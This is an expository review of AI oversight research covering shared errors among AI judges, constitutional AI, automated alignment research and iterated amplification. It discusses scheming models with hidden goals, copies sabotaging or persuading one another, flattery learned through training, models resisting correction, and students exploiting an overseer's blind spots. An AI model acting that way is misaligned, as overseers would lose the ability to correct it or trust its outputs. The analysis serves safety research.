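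Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested language models as judges of other models' answers in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's got higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They also found that a strong model learned more from a weaker supervisor's labels when the two models differed more.

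Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\phi$, they are worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. People often disagreed about these sentences too, so some of the panel's "errors" may be defensible readings.

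Choosing judges from different families may not solve this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same true-or-false statements. If the two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both accept a given false statement is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

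If two models each accept 20% of false statements and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false statement 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on a statement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that rate rose slightly. A more accurate judge may therefore help more than one from a different family, although the most accurate models also tend to share the most errors.

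When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. Contradictions can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that 61 is smaller than 72, each has made an error. Such contradictions proved that at least 11% of the jointly accepted statements were false. But this check misses a misconception that both models apply consistently, such as always calling the smaller number larger, because it produces no contradictions.

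### Written principles as a check on values

A model's values can't be checked against an answer key. The best-known alternative is constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model judges its outputs against a short list of written principles. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two phases.

In the first phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers a set of harmful requests. A copy of the model then criticises each answer in light of a randomly chosen principle, and the original model revises it (*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Developers train a new model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary requests. In the second phase, the new model writes several answers to each request, a model judges which best fits the principles, and reinforcement learning trains the new model to write answers like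 the chosen ones.

Under one principle (Anthropic, 2023), the model chooses the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". People wrote this principle, but a model interprets it, so only the text comes from outside the model. Suppose a user plans to spend their savings on a café in an empty street. A model that takes "friendly" to mean caring about what happens to the user will prefer the answer that warns them, but one that takes it to mean encouraging will prefer the answer that praises the plan, and training will make such praise more common.

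In the earlier formula, the effect of self-critique depends on how often the model accepts answers with the unwanted trait compared with answers without it. Self-critique can reduce flattery if the model flags it as a fault, but may strengthen it if the model rates it as politeness. People can then add a principle against flattery, which supplies new information, but they have to notice the problem first.

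The method works on some faults. According to *Constitutional AI*, human raters preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harmfulness. Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reports that feedback based on written principles effectively stopped models from expressing a desire for power or self-preservation. A model can presumably recognise such statements easily. The finding concerns only what the models say, not whether any underlying tendency changed.

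Self-critique can also flag problems that are not there. *Reflect* (2026), which has a model evaluate and revise its answers against a constitution, found that the model often reported violations that a separate judge did not. The revisions could also introduce violations, and the method may miss ethical concerns that the constitution does not state well. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) says that this kind of self-critique works poorly in weaker models because it relies on their ability to follow instructions.

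### When AI systems do the alignment research

Some AI safety researchers hope to use AI systems to work out how to make their successors safe. Each generation would help study and assess the next, so people would again rely on a chain of models, each checking the next. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this plan could fail even if none of the systems tries to sabotage it.

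Their argument starts from the end product, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be "scheming", which means pursuing a hidden goal. Nobody can safely measure this by giving the system power and seeing what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves. Bowkis and colleagues call such judgements "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because they have no clear criteria and human opinion about them is systematically flawed. Systems trained on human approval would learn those flaws.

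Mistakes can also enter when someone combines the evidence, even if every paper reported its own results correctly. Suppose ten papers each find that the next system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about six in a million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong in a way that undermines them all, the chance is at least 10%.

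People make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to find. Copies of one model share weights and training data, which makes their errors more correlated than those of different people. Training for human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Reviewers would also be under pressure from the volume of work, and some arguments might be too hard for people to follow.

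Joe Carlsmith's earlier essay *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) is more optimistic about part of this work. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science tends to correct its errors, but they attribute this to repeated testing. Physicists could believe in the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments counted against it. But a false assurance that a powerful AI system is safe might be discovered only after the system's release, when the damage could be irreversible.

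Another reason for hope is that research on making AI more capable also needs evaluation, so companies have a strong incentive to solve the problem. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, since alignment research may be harder to evaluate than other fields. A commenter on the essay argues that capability research has objective measures, such as revenue, and can recover from failures, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement.

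The measurements of shared errors support one premise of the pessimistic argument, that agreement among many AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it looks. But they come from quizzes and short judgements, so they do not show how often AI researchers would make the same mistake in a long project, or how often a human reviewer would catch it.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. One is to train systems on easier tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but confirming this requires a way to evaluate the harder tasks. The other is to divide a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. Some parts will still call for judgement, and existing methods do not cover how to recombine probabilities whose errors are correlated. To test either remedy, they suggest giving AI systems research projects that people completed after the systems' training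 data ended, so that the known results provide an outside check.

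## Iterated amplification: what happens to errors at each step

Iterated amplification also divides a hard judgement into parts that people can check. It is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that nobody can perform or judge directly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A person looking at the plans may choose badly, and it takes about ten years to see how well a design works. But the person can ask what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers.

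In the amplification step, the person puts these smaller questions to copies of the current model. In the distillation step, developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, without help. The improved copies help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The scheme is a form of self-distillation in which the teacher is the model plus a person and much more computation.

### What the extra computation can correct

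Suppose someone asks a model how many days February 1900 had. The model answers 29, because 1900 is divisible by 4. In plain self-distillation, the next model is trained to answer 29. In an amplified system, a person who knows the leap-year rule asks one copy of the model whether 1900 is divisible by 100 and another whether it is divisible by 400. The copies answer yes and no, so the person concludes that 1900 was not a leap year, and the next model is trained to answer 28.

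Part of this correction came from the person, who supplied the rule about centuries. The rest came from arithmetic that the model could already do but had not used in its quick answer. Amplification can therefore correct a misconception that conflicts with other things the model knows. If neither the person nor any copy had brought up the rule, the target would have stayed at 29, and every count of days that included that February would have been one day too high.

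In the 2018 implementation, four processes run at the same time:

1. A person answers some questions with the model's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer.
2. A second model learns from these records to predict what the person would do.
3. The second model takes the person's place and, with copies of the first model, answers many more questions.
4. The first model trains on those answers.

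The first model's weights carry over throughout, so this is continued training. The second model saves the person a lot of work, but it is another imperfect copy through which mistakes can reach the student.

### Results on five small tasks

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five artificial tasks, using a program instead of a person to divide the questions. In one task, the model receives a rule for rearranging 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find its position after 40 applications, the program queries the model for the item's position after 20, and then for where an item in that position ends up after another 20.

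On all five tasks, the model learned nearly as quickly as one trained on the true answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. For each task, the program had to give only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

On the rearrangement task, Christiano and colleagues also tracked accuracy at each level of difficulty. The student was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at a given level than the student was at the level below, because it needed several correct subanswers to produce one correct answer. Both losses were small enough that the model still learned to answer the hardest questions.

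The conditions were favourable because the program never divided a question wrongly and always received the true answer to basic questions, such as where the rule sends an item in one application. In the task of finding the shortest route through a network, it also checked whether the model's suggested next stop was connected to the current one. A person working on a transit system would have few outside checks as dependable as these. The tasks also had definite answers, so the results provide little evidence about values. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can divide realistic problems in this way.

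### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games, is similar to iterated amplification in that the teacher is the student plus more computation. Its network suggests moves, a search explores where they lead, and the network then trains to choose the moves the search ranked highest. The general method is called expert iteration.

In Go, the rules determine who has won. If the network overrates some formation, it will lose games by playing it, and those losses will correct the mistake. Iterated amplification has no such score. What counts as a good answer depends only on how the person divides questions and combines the replies. According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.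 This makes it usable where no score exists, but it also means that a mistake shared by the person and the model may never produce a visible loss.

### How failures compound

An answer that depends on many copies can fail far more often than any one of them. CeSIA's *Iterated Amplification*, a textbook chapter, gives figures for an argument that Christiano made in 2016. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its decisions and a task needs ten of them, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

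$$1-0.99^{10}\approx 9.6\%.$$

A student that copies the result faithfully starts the next round with an error rate of 9.6%. If each result again combines ten of its decisions, the error rate rises to 63% after the second round and almost 100% after the third.

Christiano mainly uses "failure" to mean that a copy stops trying to help, in which case it could sabotage everything that depends on it. For ordinary mistakes, the calculation is a worst case, because the person may notice a wrong subanswer or turn out not to need it. If only two of the ten replies affect the result, the failure rate doubles instead of rising tenfold.

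Christiano's proposed remedy is a further step called reliability amplification, which makes each decision more dependable before the system combines it with others.

### Voting among three copies

The simplest version of this step has three copies make each decision and takes the majority view. If each copy fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the majority fails with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon^3\approx 3\varepsilon^2.$$

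Voting lowers a failure rate of 1% to 0.03%. The chance that at least one of ten such decisions fails is then about 0.3%, so the amplified system is more reliable than the single model it started from. The failure rate falls from round to round as long as it begins below about 3.5%.

Counting votes is harder when a question has many acceptable answers, because two good copies may propose different things. In Christiano's version, the three copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and all three vote on the proposals. The benefit depends on how well the good copies recognise a bad proposal. If one copy is bad and the group adopts its proposal with probability $r$, the failure rate is roughly

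$$3\varepsilon r+3\varepsilon^2.$$

Choosing at random means $r=1/3$, so the vote does not lower the error rate. With $r=1/10$, the vote lowers a 1% error rate only to about 0.32%, and ten decisions raise it to 3.2%. Taking a further vote among the results of several votes would lower it more. If $r$ stayed the same, three layers of voting would reach 0.03% but would use 27 copies for every decision.

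According to Christiano, the copies also need roughly equal ability, since a bad copy much cleverer than the others could persuade them to accept its proposal. When a task has several steps, they must also agree on a plan. If the group followed one copy's plan and that copy later failed, the other two would be unable to continue it. Voting reduces capability somewhat, because discussion takes time that the copies could have spent on the task.

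The scheme makes progress if the gains outweigh these costs. Let amplification add $\Delta'$ to capability while multiplying the failure rate by $R'$, and let voting subtract $\Delta$ from capability while dividing the failure rate by $R$. Both capability and reliability can then grow if

$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

Each time amplification reduces reliability tenfold, it has to add more capability than voting removes in restoring that reliability. Christiano considers this plausible but far from certain.

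### Failures that all copies share

All of this assumes that the copies fail independently. CeSIA suggests having three instances of one language model diagnose a patient separately and accepting a diagnosis that at least two give. But if the model always mistakes a certain rare disease for a common one, all three instances will agree on the wrong diagnosis.

Suppose a model again fails 1% of the time, but 0.2 percentage points of this come from questions on which every copy fails. Voting cannot correct those failures, so the majority fails about $0.2\%+3\times(0.8\%)^2\approx0.22\%$ of the time. The chance that at least one of ten decisions fails is then about 2.2%, which is worse than the single model's 1% at the start. To break even after one round, at most about one in 13 of the model's failures can be shared by every copy.

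The table continues the calculation for three rounds. It assumes that each student copies its teacher perfectly and that shared failures affect the ten subquestions independently.

| Round | No vote | Vote, all failures independent | Vote, 0.2 points shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.03% | 18% |
| 3 | almost 100% | 0.0002% | 86% |

Adding voters would hardly change the last column, because almost all the remaining failures are shared. Whether the subquestions fail together or separately matters more. If one feature of a task made all ten fail together, the failure rate after the first round would be only about 0.4%.

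No study has measured the shared portion for an amplified system, but there is little reason to expect it to be below one in 13. Copies of one model have identical weights, and even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a model always gives its most likely answer, three copies with the same prompt will give the same reply, so they will share every failure. Random sampling or different prompts can vary the copies' answers, but they do not change what the model has learned.

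### Dividing questions into safer pieces

*Universality and security amplification*, by Christiano, discusses failures that copies of the same person would share. A person might feel a destructive impulse on one day in a million, and a group of ten copies would easily contain it if it struck one of them. But an argument that could persuade one copy to sabotage the group would persuade all ten if they read it. Christiano calls any situation that reliably causes such a failure an attack. Security amplification aims to build a group that is harder to attack than its members.

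The proposal is that no copy should ever see anything complicated enough to contain an attack. Each copy receives a small part of the problem, divides it further if necessary and passes the pieces on. This helps only if the pieces really are simpler than the whole, so Christiano sketches a measure of complexity. Let $\mu(Q)$ be the probability that a person inventing questions at random would come up with the question $Q$. Its complexity is then

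$$k(Q)=-\log_2\mu(Q).$$

Half the time, the person invents a question by thinking of a larger question and choosing one of its $N$ subquestions. "When did this happen?" might come up in a question about the causes of the Great Depression or in one about the effects of the Spanish flu. Because many larger questions lead to the same subquestion, it is more probable than any of them, and therefore less complex. With $N=16$, dividing a question is sure to reduce complexity if someone who saw only the subquestion would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the larger question. The subquestion then leaves out at least five bits of information about the larger question.

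If every division produces simpler questions, the process ends in basic ones that people can test in bulk. Ten people who each wrote a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. Christiano thinks that people who targeted likely attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as fast as they would with random questions, so testing the equivalent of 100 million random questions is feasible. He would feel fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contained no attack, but would not assume this of $10^{30}$.

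This method could correct a shared misconception, as the question about February 1900 shows, but only if the model handles the pieces correctly. The system could also lose some abilities. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to the researcher Wei Dai. A translator needs to see a whole sentence, so a system in which no copy sees more than a few words might eventually be able to do no more than recommend a dictionary. Nobody knows whether enough copies with such a narrow view could still solve arbitrarily hard problems.

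A group can also fail even if every copy behaves well. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which action would best achieve it. Each question is harmless on its own, but together the copies may pursue a fixed goal even after the user objects. Voting on either answer would not reveal the problem. Christiano concludes that the person dividing the questions would have to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and that gaining this understanding will require theoretical progress.

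In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered money for criticisms of the whole approach. Dai won $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn to be helpful and correctable from small pieces, and a $3,000 award went to an intuitive argument about the difficulty of security amplification. Christiano has since accepted that the main proposed method of dividing questions cannot work by itself, but still finds the general approach plausible.

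Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a broader objection in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. He argues that Christiano's answer to one difficulty tends to make another worse, and he sees no single design that would solve them all. The trade-offs above support part of this argument, since smaller pieces are safer but remove abilities, and more voting improves reliability but reduces capability.

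### Small departures over many rounds

Voting compares copies of the current model with one another, so it cannot detect an error they all inherited. Suppose an early model is slightly too reassuring. Its copies reassure the person who consults them, the next model learns from the resulting answers, and three copies of that model then vote the same way. Voting keeps the copies consistent with one another, but all of them may have moved away from what the developers intended.

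Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, compares the process to a random walk through the space of possible minds, in which every step has to pass only imperfect local tests. How far such a walk goes depends on whether anything pulls it back. Let $x_t$ be the departure after round $t$, and suppose

$$x_{t+1}=\rho\,x_t+u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is a new departure of typical size 1 and $\rho$ is the share of the old one that survives. If nothing corrects the model, $\rho$ is 1. After 100 rounds, the total is typically about 10 if the new departures are unrelated to one another, and 100 if they all point the same way. If each round instead removes a fifth of the accumulated departure, $\rho$ is 0.8, and the total levels off at about 1.7 or 5, however many rounds follow.

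The person who takes part in every round might provide that pull. Armstrong doubts it, because the person would depend on the model's copies for summaries and predictions, and the copies' phrasing could lead the person to almost any conclusion. A bias shared by all the copies would be enough to cause this, without any conspiracy. Choosing among the copies' answers could make matters worse. If the person accepts the first plan that sounds good, the next model learns to produce plans that win quick approval. Models in other experiments similarly took on traits that a judge's choices happened to favour.

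Armstrong also objects to the idea that a round can "preserve" good behaviour. A spam filter may do exactly what people want while it can only sort messages, but this does not show how it would behave if it could send them. Each new model in the chain takes on harder tasks with more options, so its predecessor's good behaviour is evidence about only part of what it will do.

Christiano's answer is to aim for a corrigible model, one that tries to help its users and keeps them able to correct it. He argues that this goal tolerates error better than a full set of values does. A model with slightly wrong values may have a reason to resist correction, whereas one that is slightly bad at helping would presumably still accept it. In the formula, corrigibility would keep $\rho$ below 1. A comment under Armstrong's post explains this reasoning but adds that the advantage may not be real, because corrigibility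 could prove as hard to learn as values.

The dispute remains almost entirely theoretical. In the experiments on implanted traits, most traits persisted or faded under plain imitation, which is some evidence against the idea that every small departure grows. But those experiments had no amplification step and measured only a few obvious traits.

Another safeguard is to have the amplified system inspect the student during training. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the system inspects the student each time the student's target changes. The inspector can use more computation than the student, but it consists largely of copies of the same model and may well miss the same things. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, similarly ask whether alignment techniques in general fail independently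 or together. In iterated amplification, combining voting, smaller questions and inspection helps most when each catches failures that the others miss.

### What the distillation step does to failures

Distillation can remove rare failures without a vote. Suppose an amplified system is asked how many days February 1900 had, and it correctly answers 28 in 99% of its runs and gives assorted wrong answers in the rest. A student trained on many of these runs learns to give 28 a probability of about 99%. If the student always gives its most likely answer, it is right every time, as a majority vote over the teacher's runs would be. If it samples its answers, it still fails about 1% of the time. If the teacher consistently answers 29, the student learns that error and repeats it under either method.

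Imperfect copying also adds new failures, which is how Christiano and colleagues explain why their student always stayed below its teacher. With the vote of three and ten decisions per task, the failure rate stays low over a long chain only if copying adds less than about 0.8 percentage points each round, assuming that the student samples its answers and that the added amount is fixed. If copying adds 0.5 points, the rate settles at about 0.6%. If it adds a full point, the rate is 2.0% after five rounds, 3.7% after ten and over 50% after fourteen.

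Christiano prefers to distill by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, with the amplified system scoring the student's actions. He argues that this provides some reliability amplification. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and the overseer gives an arbitrary score 1% of the time. A disastrous action that deserves 0 then receives at most 0.01 on average, while a good action that deserves 0.9 receives at least 0.89. The student still learns to prefer the good action, whereas a perfect imitator of the same overseer would fail in 1% of its decisions.

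The argument works if the overseer misjudges any given action 1% of the time. An overseer that always gives full marks to one disastrous action in a hundred is also wrong 1% of the time, but repetition doesn't average out that mistake. A student that searches for high scores is especially likely to find that action, so reward-based training could turn the overseer's rare mistake into the student's normal behaviour. Christiano adds that real reinforcement learning never finds exactly the best behaviour, so some failures remain and could still compound.

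*Announcing the Farlamp project* describes Richard Möhn's plan to measure these effects by making the overseer in the 2018 system fail on purpose and seeing when the overall failure rate rose or fell, with both imitation and reinforcement learning. He wanted to find out whether amplification needs a separate reliability step. In the first experiments, with a very small model on easy tasks, the student learned to be more reliable than its overseer. This would be expected if the student averages out random failures, and it doesn't conflict with the 2018 result, since the program that divided the questions there made no random mistakes. Möhn reported that the other results either confirmed how the code worked or were useless because of errors in the experiments.

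Christiano funded nine months of this work between January 2019 and January 2020. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) announced that Möhn had stopped trying to become an alignment researcher, and the project remained unfinished. No later experiment seems to have tracked an amplified system's failure rate over many rounds when the overseer makes mistakes.

The closest evidence comes from single rounds of training. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from GPT-2, a much weaker model. On standard language tasks, this recovered most of the performance that training on human labels would have given, so the student did not simply copy its teacher's errors. The method worked less well on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people prefer, and the student sometimes learned to imitate the weaker model's mistakes. GPT-4 also knew far more than its teacher from the start,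 whereas a student in iterated amplification starts out knowing no more than the copies that teach it.
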